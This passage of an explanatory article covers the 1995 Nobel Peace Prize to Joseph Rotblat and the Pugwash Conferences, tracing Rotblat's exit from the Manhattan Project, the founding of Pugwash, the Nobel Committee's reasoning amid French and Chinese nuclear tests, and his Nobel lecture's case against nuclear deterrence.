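# The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize to Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences

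## Who were Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences?

On 13 October 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee, a five-member body appointed by Norway's parliament, divided the Nobel Peace Prize equally between the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. It honoured them for working to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics and, eventually, to eliminate the weapons.

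Rotblat was 86 when the prize was announced. He had worked on the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, left the project before the bomb was tested, and spent most of the next fifty years campaigning against nuclear weapons. The Pugwash Conferences (usually called Pugwash, after the Canadian village where they began) are private international meetings, held since 1957, where scientists and others discuss arms control as individuals rather than as government delegates. Rotblat helped found them and was their president in 1995.

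Much of the argument over these weapons is about nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Governments that own nuclear weapons have generally justified them this way. The main legal limit on their spread is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which bars most states from acquiring them and commits the five recognised nuclear states to pursue disarmament. Its members extended it indefinitely in May 1995. A test ban makes new weapons harder to develop, because a state that cannot explode a new design has trouble knowing whether it works. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space for the states that joined it, but left underground tests legal. In autumn 1995 diplomats were still negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions.

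### From Warsaw to Los Alamos

Rotblat grew up in Warsaw in a Jewish family that fell into poverty when his father's business failed in 1914. He worked as an electrician, then studied physics at the Free University under Ludwik Wertenstein, who had worked with Marie Curie in Paris. His biographer Andrew Brown credits him with more than a dozen papers by the late 1930s (*The physicist who fought war and cancer*, 2025). In April 1939 he moved to Liverpool to learn about the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, was building there.

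By then Rotblat was already thinking about an atomic bomb. Physicists had just learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes it. Rotblat's experiments in Poland showed that the splitting releases more neutrons. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that this finding led him to see how a chain reaction could occur. If the reaction ran fast enough, it would cause an explosion.

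In August 1939 Rotblat went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola. She was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought her unfit to travel, so he left without her, days before Germany invaded. The Nazis murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp, and he learned of her death only in 1945.

On the same visit, Rotblat showed his rough calculations to his teacher, Wertenstein. Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with them and declined to advise him, but said he would not do such work himself. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Sherwin also records that the speed of Poland's defeat changed Rotblat's mind. Rotblat reasoned that if Hitler might get a bomb, only the threat of nuclear retaliation would stop him from using it. That autumn he took the idea to Chadwick and began work.

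The British and American efforts merged under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, and the Americans required members of the British team to be British subjects. Other refugee scientists took citizenship overnight, but Rotblat refused because he meant to go home to Poland after the war. Chadwick persuaded General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), to make an exception.

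Rotblat probably reached the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, several weeks after January 1944, the date he remembered. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, notes in a comment on a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Groves's appointment book records a visit by Rotblat to his Washington office on 25 February, on his way into the project. Rotblat's task at Los Alamos was to measure the gamma rays that fission gives off. He survived a serious radiation accident there.

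### His own account of leaving

For forty years Rotblat said little in public about why he had left. He told the story in 1985 in "Leaving the Bomb Project", an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints a long extract as *Rotblat Account*.

Rotblat dated his first shock to March 1944, when he was lodging with the Chadwicks. Groves, who often came to dinner, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt that an ally was being betrayed. He grew more uneasy as he talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news and who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. The scale of the American effort also made him doubt that Germany, which was fighting on several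 fronts, could build a bomb first. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

He also tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the scientists who gave these reasons were the minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

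Rotblat had difficulty leaving Los Alamos. The intelligence chief there showed Chadwick a thick dossier in which agents accused Rotblat of planning to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat called this rubbish with a grain of truth. He had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. In an unpublished article excerpted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he said that they discussed books, the war, his wife and his hopes of returning to Poland, but never the bomb. He suspected that an eavesdropper had garbled their conversation. Many of the dates in the dossier were easy to disprove, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. A contributor to The New York Review of Books who heard the story from Rotblat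 adds that security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife.

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The Nobel Prize website's facts page, *Joseph Rotblat*, dates his withdrawal to 1943, which cannot be right because he did not reach Los Alamos until 1944. On the journey he lost a box that, by his account, held all his documents, including research notes and correspondence. Chadwick had helped him put it on the train from Washington to New York, but it was gone when Rotblat arrived.

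### What the archive changed

Rotblat's papers, now at the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge, do not fully support his account. Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, found documents inconsistent with some aspects of it. The clearest example is the lost box. If everything went missing on the train, nothing from Los Alamos should remain, yet the archive's catalogue, Cambridge University Library's *Nuclear physics and medical physics research, 1937*, lists a small group of papers from his work there in 1944. He may have carried some papers separately or got copies later. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* also repeats a long-standing suspicion that the Los Alamos security chief had the box seized. Either way, "all my documents" was an overstatement, though it has little to do with why he left.

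Brown argues that Rotblat was pushed out of the project rather than simply walking out. Groves had reluctantly let French scientists work on the project's Canadian side. After the liberation of France, they wanted to return to Paris and see their old chief, the communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Groves objected, a row between London and Washington followed, and it suited Chadwick to clear the British team of anyone who was not British, including Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. Brown presented these findings in July 2011 at a conference session organised by British Pugwash, as its *Rotblat* (2011) records, and again at a meeting in June 2012, which Wellerstein (2012) described the next day in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*.

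How much this explains depends on the order of events, which is uncertain. Wellerstein dates the French trouble to December 1944. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick brought him the news about Germany in October, and that right after that conversation he decided to leave. If so, he had asked to leave before the French trouble began, and that trouble would explain why Chadwick let him go after first warning him of unpleasantness with the Americans. But the October date rests on Rotblat's memory. Sherwin questioned it immediately, because Alsos, the American intelligence mission that established how little the Germans had done, had not found its evidence by that October. Rotblat insisted that there had been earlier intelligence.

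Rotblat worded Groves's remark differently over the years. In 1985 subduing the Soviets was the real purpose of the bomb; in 1989 he told Sherwin that Groves had called it one purpose of the project; and in Spencer's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* it is the true purpose. Rotblat admitted in 1985 that he was giving the meaning and could not vouch for the words. It is easy to believe that Groves said something of the kind. Norris notes that Groves was at Los Alamos twice in March 1944, and Groves testified under oath in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. Wellerstein also finds the anecdote plausible, if a little "too perfect". But the remark does not explain when Rotblat left, since he stayed about nine months after hearing it. The news about Germany fits the timing better, and Rotblat himself treated it as decisive.

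Rotblat also had private reasons, and he never quite hid them. Wellerstein quotes Rotblat's early caveat that "all extraneous personal elements are left out", though not because they were unimportant. Rotblat told Sherwin that the cover story about his wife was partly true.

So Rotblat resigned for several reasons, not only on principle, and his departure was convenient to other people. But he did leave in December 1944, while Germany was still fighting and more than seven months before Hiroshima, and the archive contains no evidence that he invented his objection afterwards. Brown, who has done the most to revise the story, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the 1985 version and "no less noble".

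### Medicine and the hydrogen bomb

Rotblat went back to Liverpool and nuclear physics. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 deepened the despair he had felt since learning of Tola's death, and he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics, where his knowledge would help people directly. He made both changes gradually. He took British citizenship in 1946, helped to set up the Atomic Scientists' Association, and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the uses and dangers of nuclear energy. But for some years he went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme, as Brown pointed out in the talk that Wellerstein heard. In 1950 he became professor of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, where he studied the effects of radiation on living tissue.

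That expertise brought him into politics. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. Rotblat worked out from an analysis of the dust that the bomb had three stages. A fission explosion set off fusion, which set off a much larger round of fission that produced most of the fallout. American officials had tried to conceal the bomb's design. Rotblat shared his findings with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom he had met on a BBC television programme about the test.

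### The manifesto and the village

Russell gave a radio talk on the danger in December 1954, and the response encouraged him to seek a joint statement from eminent scientists. He wrote first to Albert Einstein. Rotblat's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001) describes how Russell, flying to Paris on 18 April 1955, heard from the captain that Einstein had died and feared that the plan was lost. At his hotel, he found a letter waiting with Einstein's signature.

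Eleven people signed what became the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and all but Rotblat and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld had already won Nobel Prizes. Russell had wanted signatories from both left and right, though Infeld was the only one from a communist country. Russell read the text to a packed press conference in London on 9 July 1955. He asked Rotblat to chair it because Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions about the bomb. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to give up war itself, and called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss how to avert the danger.

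Rotblat already had an agenda for such a meeting. He and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had been planning one since Stalin's death in 1953 made contact with Soviet colleagues possible, but they lacked a place and money. Within days of the press conference, Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist in Ohio, offered to pay for a gathering at his house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, the village where he was born. The organisers at first paid little attention to his offer because India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, wanted to host the meeting. They sent invitations to a meeting in New Delhi, planned for December 1956. After the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, Russell cancelled and Indian support lapsed, so the organisers cabled Eaton to ask whether his offer still stood.

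Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash in July 1957, including Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist. They discussed the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control, and the responsibility of scientists. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants agreed on most of the main points and voted unanimously to continue. He attributed this to scientific habits of argument and to many of them knowing one another's work, as about 70 per cent were physicists. Rotblat was himself a founder, however, and the founders had chosen the participants, which may also help explain the agreement.

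### How a meeting worked

A committee of five, chaired by Russell and including Rotblat and Rabinowitch, took charge. In December 1957 they spent two days arguing over what kind of meetings to hold. Rabinowitch wanted conferences where scientists could clarify their own thinking. The physicist Leo Szilard, who attended although he was not on the committee, pressed for smaller meetings on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. They decided to do both, and eventually held an annual conference and up to ten small workshops a year, each on one topic. Large public events were rare, though nearly 10,000 people came to hear Russell and others speak in Vienna in 1958.

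Pugwash worked by custom and had no written constitution. Participants came by invitation and as individuals, and nobody spoke for a government, a university or even a national group. The organisers kept the press out, especially from the workshops. A Soviet or American physicist could therefore try out a proposal that an official negotiator could not have raised without committing their government to it.

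The conferences reached governments through their participants. According to Rotblat in Physics Today, the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not want its people outranked by the Westerners, so it sent some of its best scientists, including Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, who had influence with Soviet decision-makers and were willing to depart from the official line. In Britain, Rotblat persuaded John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to suggest names for the 1958 conference, but resisted a later official attempt to take over the meetings. The meetings continued when the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan interrupted official relations between Washington and Moscow.

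The privacy of the talks made it easier for Western critics to call Pugwash a tool of Soviet propaganda. It also leaves historians with little public record from which to judge how much the talks shaped any particular treaty.

Rotblat ran the organisation as secretary-general until 1973 and became its president in 1988. During the Cold War, Pugwash had concentrated on limited agreements that might slow the arms race. After the Berlin Wall fell, its members returned to the larger aim of a world without nuclear weapons, and in 1993 they published a study, co-edited by Rotblat, of whether such a world was desirable and feasible.

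## Why did the Nobel Committee choose them in 1995?

The committee explained the award in a four-paragraph citation on 13 October 1995, and its chairman, the historian Francis Sejersted, gave a fuller account at the ceremony in Oslo on 10 December. Sejersted also told reporters on the day of the announcement that the prize was partly a protest against nuclear testing. The protest appears in neither the citation nor the speech, so how much the tests influenced the decision has to be inferred from dates.

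### The citation

The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) cites Rotblat and Pugwash for work towards two aims. The nearer aim was to diminish the part that nuclear arms play in international politics. A government can do this without scrapping any warheads, for instance by promising no first use, which means using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. The other aim was to eliminate the weapons "in the longer run", with no date given. Both aims fit Pugwash, which worked on limited agreements during the Cold War and returned to abolition afterwards.

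The committee split the prize, worth about a million dollars, equally between Rotblat and Pugwash. It could have given Pugwash the whole prize, because the statutes of the Nobel Foundation, which manages Alfred Nobel's money, allow a prize to go to an institution. Ten years earlier, the committee had given the full sum to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a group that American and Soviet doctors had set up together. In its *Press release* (1985), the Norwegian Nobel Committee invited that group's two founders only to collect the prize on its behalf. Rotblat, however, received half in his own name. To explain why it singled him out, the committee said he had signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and had been the most important figure in Pugwash ever since. It did not mention his departure from Los Alamos, which the newspapers emphasised.

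The committee noted that 1995 marked fifty years since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and forty since the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. It praised Pugwash for recognising that scientists are responsible for their inventions. It also credited the conferences with bringing scientists and decision-makers together across political divides to work on proposals for reducing the nuclear threat.

Pugwash had met in Hiroshima that July and declared that the world now had a chance to move closer to Pugwash's goals of destroying all nuclear arms and, ultimately, settling disputes by means other than war. The committee cited this declaration and hoped that the prize would prompt political leaders everywhere to work harder for nuclear disarmament.

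The committee did not specify which leaders it meant, and it named neither France nor China, the only recognised nuclear powers still testing. The omission was almost certainly deliberate. The committee referred to the July conference, so it finished the text after France had announced its tests in June. France had carried out two by the time the text was published. By leaving both countries out, the committee addressed all the nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, which had stopped testing but still owned most of the weapons.

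### Sejersted's argument

Sejersted's *Award ceremony speech* largely argued against relying on nuclear deterrence. He began by noting that a state had already used nuclear weapons in an extreme situation, and that no irrational despot had given the order. Such situations could arise again. Smaller arsenals would reduce the risk in the short term, but in the longer term states had to destroy all the weapons, as the United Nations General Assembly had proposed in its first resolution, in January 1946. But nobody can ban the knowledge of how to build them, and Sejersted concluded that the only real guarantee was probably a world without war.

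Sejersted then turned to Nobel, who had hoped for a time that more powerful weapons would deter people from fighting. But the will Nobel signed in November 1895 left the peace prize to whoever had done most for fraternity between nations, for the abolition or reduction of standing armies, and for peace congresses. Sejersted took this as a moral idea of peace, in which disarmament and fraternity replace fear. That reading is reasonable, but the passage is only a few lines long, and the omission of deterrence does not prove that Nobel had rejected it. Sejersted did not mention that Pugwash also fits the will more literally, since it had been holding something very like peace congresses for 38 years.

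Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project was Sejersted's main example of moral choice. He saw it as an act of great courage and as evidence that the bomb had not been inevitable, since people who knew they could build it could still have decided not to. Rotblat's resignation shows that one physicist could refuse, even if his motives are disputed, but the project finished the bomb without him. To show that the bomb was avoidable, Sejersted would have needed a case where enough people refused to work on a project that it stopped, or where a government that could have built the weapon chose not to.

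He then turned from Rotblat to scientists in general, who he believed bear responsibility for things only they can develop. He said Pugwash's message to them was that they must both work against the harm done by earlier discoveries and assess the consequences of new ones in advance. Rotblat's life shows how hard the second duty is. He foresaw the atomic bomb in 1939 and started working on it because of what he foresaw.

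Near the end, Sejersted cited the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", where people who see no escape from a shared danger swing between "hysteria and apathy". He thought Rotblat and Pugwash's greatest achievement might be that they had avoided both more consistently than anyone else. They had described the danger clearly, insisted that there was a way out, and worked for modest agreements without giving up on abolition.

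### How much did Pugwash influence arms control?

Sejersted also credited Pugwash with practical results. He said it "probably played a not insignificant part" in the 1963 test ban, the 1968 NPT, the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1972 SALT I agreement, which limited American and Soviet long-range missiles.

He was right to hedge. The journalist Fred Barbash, who interviewed Rotblat on the day of the announcement, reported that no single treaty could be traced precisely to Pugwash discussions, citing historians of the nuclear era and Rotblat himself. Eni Faleomavaega (1995), the delegate for American Samoa, reprinted Barbash's article and several Reuters reports in the Congressional Record under the title *Joseph Rotblat, Nobel Peace Prize Winner, Condemns French Nuclear Tests*. Barbash added that Pugwash scientists had worked on difficult problems, such as missile defence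 and the monitoring of a test ban, long before governments negotiated over them. He wrote that people credited the meetings with at least a subtle influence on nearly every major arms accord of the period.

The test ban is the most concrete example. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* (1995), a joint American and Soviet proposal for seismic monitoring, made at a Pugwash session in the 1960s, made it easier to negotiate a ban on some tests. But the 1963 treaty hardly depended on the proposal, because seismic monitoring matters most for underground explosions, which the treaty left legal. The proposal may still have helped to keep the two sides talking.

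For the NPT, Barbash relied on Pugwash's official history, which dates the first discussion of the idea to a Pugwash meeting in 1958. Pugwash had an interest in telling the story this way, and even if it is correct, ten years of diplomacy separate the meeting from the treaty. The evidence for the 1972 agreements is thinner. Cathcart (1995) wrote in *Quiet anti-nuclear crusader who made the world listen* that the basis of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers signed alongside SALT I, was "often said" to have been laid at Pugwash meetings, but he did not identify who said so. On biological weapons, Barbash reported only that Pugwash had discussed their spread early.

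Rotblat made a much larger claim about the end of the Cold War. He said that Pugwash had greatly influenced Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to end the arms race and deserved the prize partly for this, according to the Associated Press' *Nobel Peace Prize Condemns Nukes* (1995). He told Barbash that Yevgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's main science advisers, took part in Pugwash and helped persuade Gorbachev not to try to match the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

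This account at least identifies an adviser and a decision, but its link between Pugwash and Velikhov is weak. Velikhov may well have changed Gorbachev's mind, but a Soviet scientist could have reached the same view of Reagan's plan without attending Pugwash. The claim also came from Pugwash's president on the day of its greatest success. That same day, Rotblat told Barbash that he had never been able to say precisely how much the discussions had influenced the Soviet position on arms limitation.

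So the evidence supports "probably" and "not insignificant", but nothing much stronger. In his next sentence, Sejersted dropped the "probably" and called Pugwash a major contributor to the change of mentality behind disarmament since the Cold War. That claim is even harder to check than influence on a treaty. The committee had been more careful in its October citation, which credits Pugwash with constructive proposals and mentions no treaty.

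### The French and Chinese tests

China had never stopped testing nuclear weapons. France had not tested one since 1991 and had observed a formal moratorium since 1992, but Jacques Chirac, who became president in May 1995, announced in June that he would end it.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Nominations for the peace prize close |
| 15 May | China explodes a weapon underground at Lop Nur, days after the indefinite extension of the NPT |
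| 13 June | Chirac announces a new series of French tests in the South Pacific |
| July | Pugwash meets in Hiroshima |
| 17 August | China tests again |
| 5 September | France explodes a device of about 8 kilotons under Mururoa Atoll |
| 1 October | France explodes a device of about 110 kilotons under Fangataufa Atoll |
| 13 October | The committee announces the prize |

Faleomavaega estimated that the second French device was seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

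The first French test caused an international row. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sea Boils, Nations Protest, Paris Shrugs After Atoll Test* reports that New Zealand and Chile recalled their ambassadors and Japan lodged an official protest, while the French foreign minister said up to seven more tests would go ahead. Chirac argued that France had to check its arsenal before it gave up testing for good. The Australian government answered that French and Chinese tests could wreck the CTBT negotiations by encouraging other countries to develop nuclear weapons. It was especially angry with France for testing in Polynesia when China at least tested on its own soil.

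The prize came less than two weeks after the second explosion. "One of the reasons for the prize is a sort of protest", Sejersted told reporters in Oslo, against nuclear testing and nuclear arms in general. When Reuters Television asked about France, he said that there was a specific message to the French, but that the protest covered all tests and all nuclear armaments. Some reporters dropped these qualifications. The Associated Press began its story by saying that the prize had become "a weapon" against nations that own and test nuclear arms.

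The tests cannot explain why anybody nominated Rotblat or Pugwash. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Special Regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* (1905) require nominations to arrive before 1 February, although committee members may add names at their first meeting after that date. On 1 February 1995, Chirac was still mayor of Paris and the French moratorium was in force. Committee members could have added a name in response to his plans only if they held that first meeting in mid-June or later, which is hard to believe because the committee announces its choice in October.

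Pugwash was also a familiar candidate. Digitalarkivet's *Nominasjoner til Nobels fredspris* shows that the Norwegian Anders Bratholm proposed it for the 1968 prize, and an entry in the Nobel archive, *Nomination for Nobel Peace Prize*, shows that he did so again in 1969. The 1995 choice was still a surprise. Barbash noted that neither Rotblat nor Pugwash had been on any of the short lists the Norwegian press published beforehand.

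The tests could still have affected the decision itself. The committee now usually takes until September to decide, according to the Nobel Peace Center's *The Nobel Year*. If it kept the same timetable in 1995, its members were deciding just as France resumed testing and the protests began. The tests may have led them to choose a candidate they were already considering. Or the members may have chosen Rotblat and Pugwash for other reasons, and Sejersted may then have used the announcement to make a point about France.

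### The anniversaries

Unlike the tests, the anniversaries were predictable. Anyone writing a nomination in January 1995 knew that the fiftieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing fell that year, so it could have influenced both the nomination and the decision.

Observers have long suspected the committee of marking these dates. The Associated Press (2005) noted that it had honoured campaigners against nuclear weapons in 1975, 1985 and 1995. The 2005 prize went to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei. In *Award ceremony speech*, the committee's chairman, Ole Danbolt Mjøs (2005), admitted that, given the earlier awards, it was "difficult for the Committee to deny the charge". But he said that the members had not planned this in 2005 and had noticed the pattern only after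 choosing from 199 candidates. The director of the Peace Research Institute Oslo also gave the Associated Press a topical explanation, saying he saw in the prize a hope that the agency could resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

The pattern is weaker than it looks. In 1985 the committee tied its award to the arms negotiations then under way and left Hiroshima out of the citation. In *Award ceremony speech*, its chairman, Egil Aarvik (1985), mentioned the bomb of "forty years ago" only while describing a visit to a Japanese peace museum. The 1975 laureate, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, was a human rights campaigner as well as a critic of the arms race. *Nuclear Disarmament and The Nobel Peace Prize* (Olsson and Urdal, 2017) leaves him out of its survey of nuclear disarmament laureates. The survey includes awards from 1962, 1982, 1990, 2009 and 2017, none of which fell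 on a round anniversary of the bombing. The committee honoured Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, in 2024, one year before the eightieth anniversary. In 2015 and 2025 it chose laureates who had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The committee cited the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. That anniversary and the nuclear tests were both good reasons to honour an opponent of nuclear weapons in 1995, but neither explains why the committee picked Rotblat and Pugwash in particular. The fortieth anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto explains the choice better. Rotblat was 86 and the manifesto's last living signatory, and the Nobel Foundation's statutes rule out prizes for the dead. If the committee wanted to honour a signatory for the anniversary, he was the only person it could choose, and it could not safely wait for the manifesto's fiftieth.

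### The sealed files

The committee's papers may partly explain the choice. The statutes keep them closed for at least fifty years after a decision, or until at least October 2045 for this prize. In practice the committee opens them a little sooner. Reuters' *Nobel Prize body knew Kissinger's 1973 Vietnam deal unlikely to bring peace* (2023) dates the release of the 1973 papers to 1 January 2023, and the Nobel Peace Center's *Historical Nobel Peace Prize Laureates* (2025) advertised a public discussion of the 1975 papers for March 2025. On that schedule, the 1995 files should open early in 2045.

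The committee's files can change how people see an award. The 1973 papers showed that the committee knew the Vietnam War was unlikely to end soon when it honoured the American diplomat Henry Kissinger and the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho. The 1995 files should show who nominated Rotblat and Pugwash, and on what grounds. But the statutes forbid the committee to record its members' disagreements, so the files are unlikely to show whether any member objected to using the prize as a protest.

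## What did Rotblat ask for in his Nobel lecture?

In his lecture in Oslo on 10 December 1995, Rotblat asked the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, scientists to stop making them, and citizens of every country to help abolish war. He took the lecture's title, "Remember Your Humanity", from the closing words of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto.

In *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) began by admitting that science deserved its association with death and destruction. Governments had decided to bomb Japan and build huge arsenals, but scientists on both sides had kept the arms race going for four decades. He quoted Lord Zuckerman, long the British government's chief scientific adviser, who believed that technicians in laboratories, not commanders in the field, first propose new warheads.

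### The case against nuclear deterrence

The recognised nuclear states had promised complete disarmament in the NPT and repeated the promise in May 1995. Rotblat thought they would not keep it while they relied on deterrence, which a recent American policy review had reaffirmed.

Rotblat used dismantling rates to show that the United States and Russia could disarm further than they planned. Each was dismantling about 2,000 warheads a year, fast enough to eliminate every warhead in the world in a little over ten years. But their plans would leave some 15,000 warheads, including reserves, after START II, an agreement on long-range weapons that neither had yet ratified. Rotblat put the average yield of these warheads at 20 Hiroshima bombs, equivalent to 300,000 Hiroshima bombs in total. At the same rate, dismantling them too would have taken less than four more years.

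The figure of 300,000 measures explosive energy, which overstates the destruction. The area a blast flattens grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 20 times as powerful flattens about seven times the area. Measured by area, the 15,000 warheads would equal about 110,000 Hiroshima bombs, still far more than the number of cities in the world.

Rotblat said there was no direct evidence that nuclear weapons had prevented a third world war, as their defenders claimed. He told a story about two men who boast of their countries' ancient technology. One has dug up a wire and takes it as proof that his ancestors had the telegraph. The other has dug deeper, found nothing, and takes that as proof that his ancestors had wireless. Rotblat said people did know that nuclear weapons had nearly caused a world war, in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Millions of lives had depended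 on whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would yield to an American ultimatum.

Some defenders also claimed that nuclear weapons prevent wars of every kind. Rotblat pointed out that tens of millions of people had died in wars since 1945, and that nuclear states had fought in several of them and lost two. He did not name the two, but probably meant Vietnam and Afghanistan. He also thought that deterrence encouraged other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, because if the strongest and least threatened states need them for security, those states can hardly deny that weak and threatened ones need them too.

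A defender of deterrence can answer much of this. The doctrine's more careful supporters claim only that it prevents nuclear attacks and all-out war between great powers, so Vietnam and Afghanistan do not refute it. Great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before August 1945 and none in the fifty years after. In the Cuban crisis both leaders drew back, in large part because they feared nuclear war. Even John Holdren, the American physicist who gave the Nobel lecture on behalf of Pugwash, found the argument for minimum deterrence "halfway persuasive" (Holdren, 1996, *Arms limitation and peace building in the post-cold-war world*). Under minimum deterrence, a state keeps nuclear weapons only to discourage others from using theirs. Holdren added that the Pugwash Council thought even this case was temporary.

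But fifty years without nuclear war is weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for fifty years, and would then face about a 40 per cent chance of one in the next fifty. Holdren thought the peace owed more to luck than either hawks or doves admitted. In a 2002 passage quoted in Pomper's *IN MEMORIAM*, Rotblat put the objection in moral terms, saying that everyone who accepts deterrence takes part in a gamble with civilisation. Neither supporters nor critics of deterrence can measure that risk, or the risk of a large conventional war in a world without nuclear weapons.

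More recent events are just as hard to interpret. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director, Karim Haggag, treats the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence. But both countries also took steps to avoid escalation, and a defender of deterrence would credit the weapons for that.

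### From no first use to a convention

Rotblat asked the nuclear powers to sign a treaty promising never to use nuclear weapons first. He said that several studies and a number of senior military and political figures had concluded that conventional forces could deal with every conflict except one between nuclear states. If so, nuclear weapons served only to deter a nuclear attack, and the states that had them could safely sign. They could then reduce their arsenals together, since each would need fewer weapons as the others' stocks fell. Once they reached zero, a Nuclear Weapons Convention would ban anyone from possessing them. Rotblat said that a Pugwash study had already suggested ways to verify the ban, and that governments could start negotiating at once because talks would not commit them to anything.

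The first step, a promise of no first use, is harder than Rotblat made it sound. A government that fears a stronger conventional army may want the option of using nuclear weapons first, and so may an ally that relies on its protection. The promise is also easy to break in a crisis.

Holdren proposed a physical safeguard to go with the promise. He wanted every nuclear state to move to "zero alert", for example by taking warheads off missiles and storing them separately, so that a launch would take hours or days to prepare. A state whose weapons could survive an attack would still be able to retaliate, but a false alarm could hardly start a war.

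Holdren described six dangers in his lecture, starting with the accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. He also feared that Cold War habits would reverse the arms cuts, that more countries would acquire weapons of mass destruction, and that surplus warheads and their contents would be stolen, sold or reused. The last two dangers were local wars, and poverty combined with environmental damage. He asked for a test ban without loopholes for small explosions, which Rotblat did not discuss in his lecture. Rotblat spent much of his time on the people who design the weapons.

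### Is science neutral?

Rotblat thought only a few scientists had disgraced themselves by driving the arms race. He was more concerned with the many who do basic research without thinking much about its effects, and believe that science is neutral or has nothing to do with politics. He called this an ivory-tower attitude and said that the Hiroshima bomb had demolished the tower.

Rotblat (1999), in *The social conscience of scientists*, gave the reasoning that the lecture lacked. He argued that discoveries once took decades to be used, and engineers elsewhere did the practical work. Now the same people may make a discovery and apply it soon afterwards, so they cannot disclaim the results. He also borrowed arguments from the mathematician Michael Atiyah, then president of Pugwash. Atiyah said that scientists should care what happens to their discoveries, as parents should care what happens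 to their children. He added that scientists understand the technical problems better than most politicians and can warn of dangers early.

Lewis Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London, disagreed in a 2002 reply on the Nobel Prize website. He argued that knowledge is neutral, that ethical questions arise only when someone applies it to make a product, and that scientists cannot foresee the applications. In the 1960s, biologists moved the nuclei of adult frog cells into eggs to learn whether genes switch off permanently as an embryo grows. The resulting frogs were clones, but cloning was incidental to the experiment.

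The frog example is a good argument against blaming researchers for everything that follows from their work. It does not apply to weapons designers, who know from the start how their work will be used. Rotblat's work on fission is an intermediate case, because he foresaw the bomb only after the discovery that made it possible.

### Bethe's call to stop

Rotblat then asked whether any scientist should work on weapons of mass destruction, and answered by quoting Hans Bethe. Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, had directed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos and was the most senior survivor of the Manhattan Project. He had issued a short statement for the fiftieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and Rotblat read it out in full.

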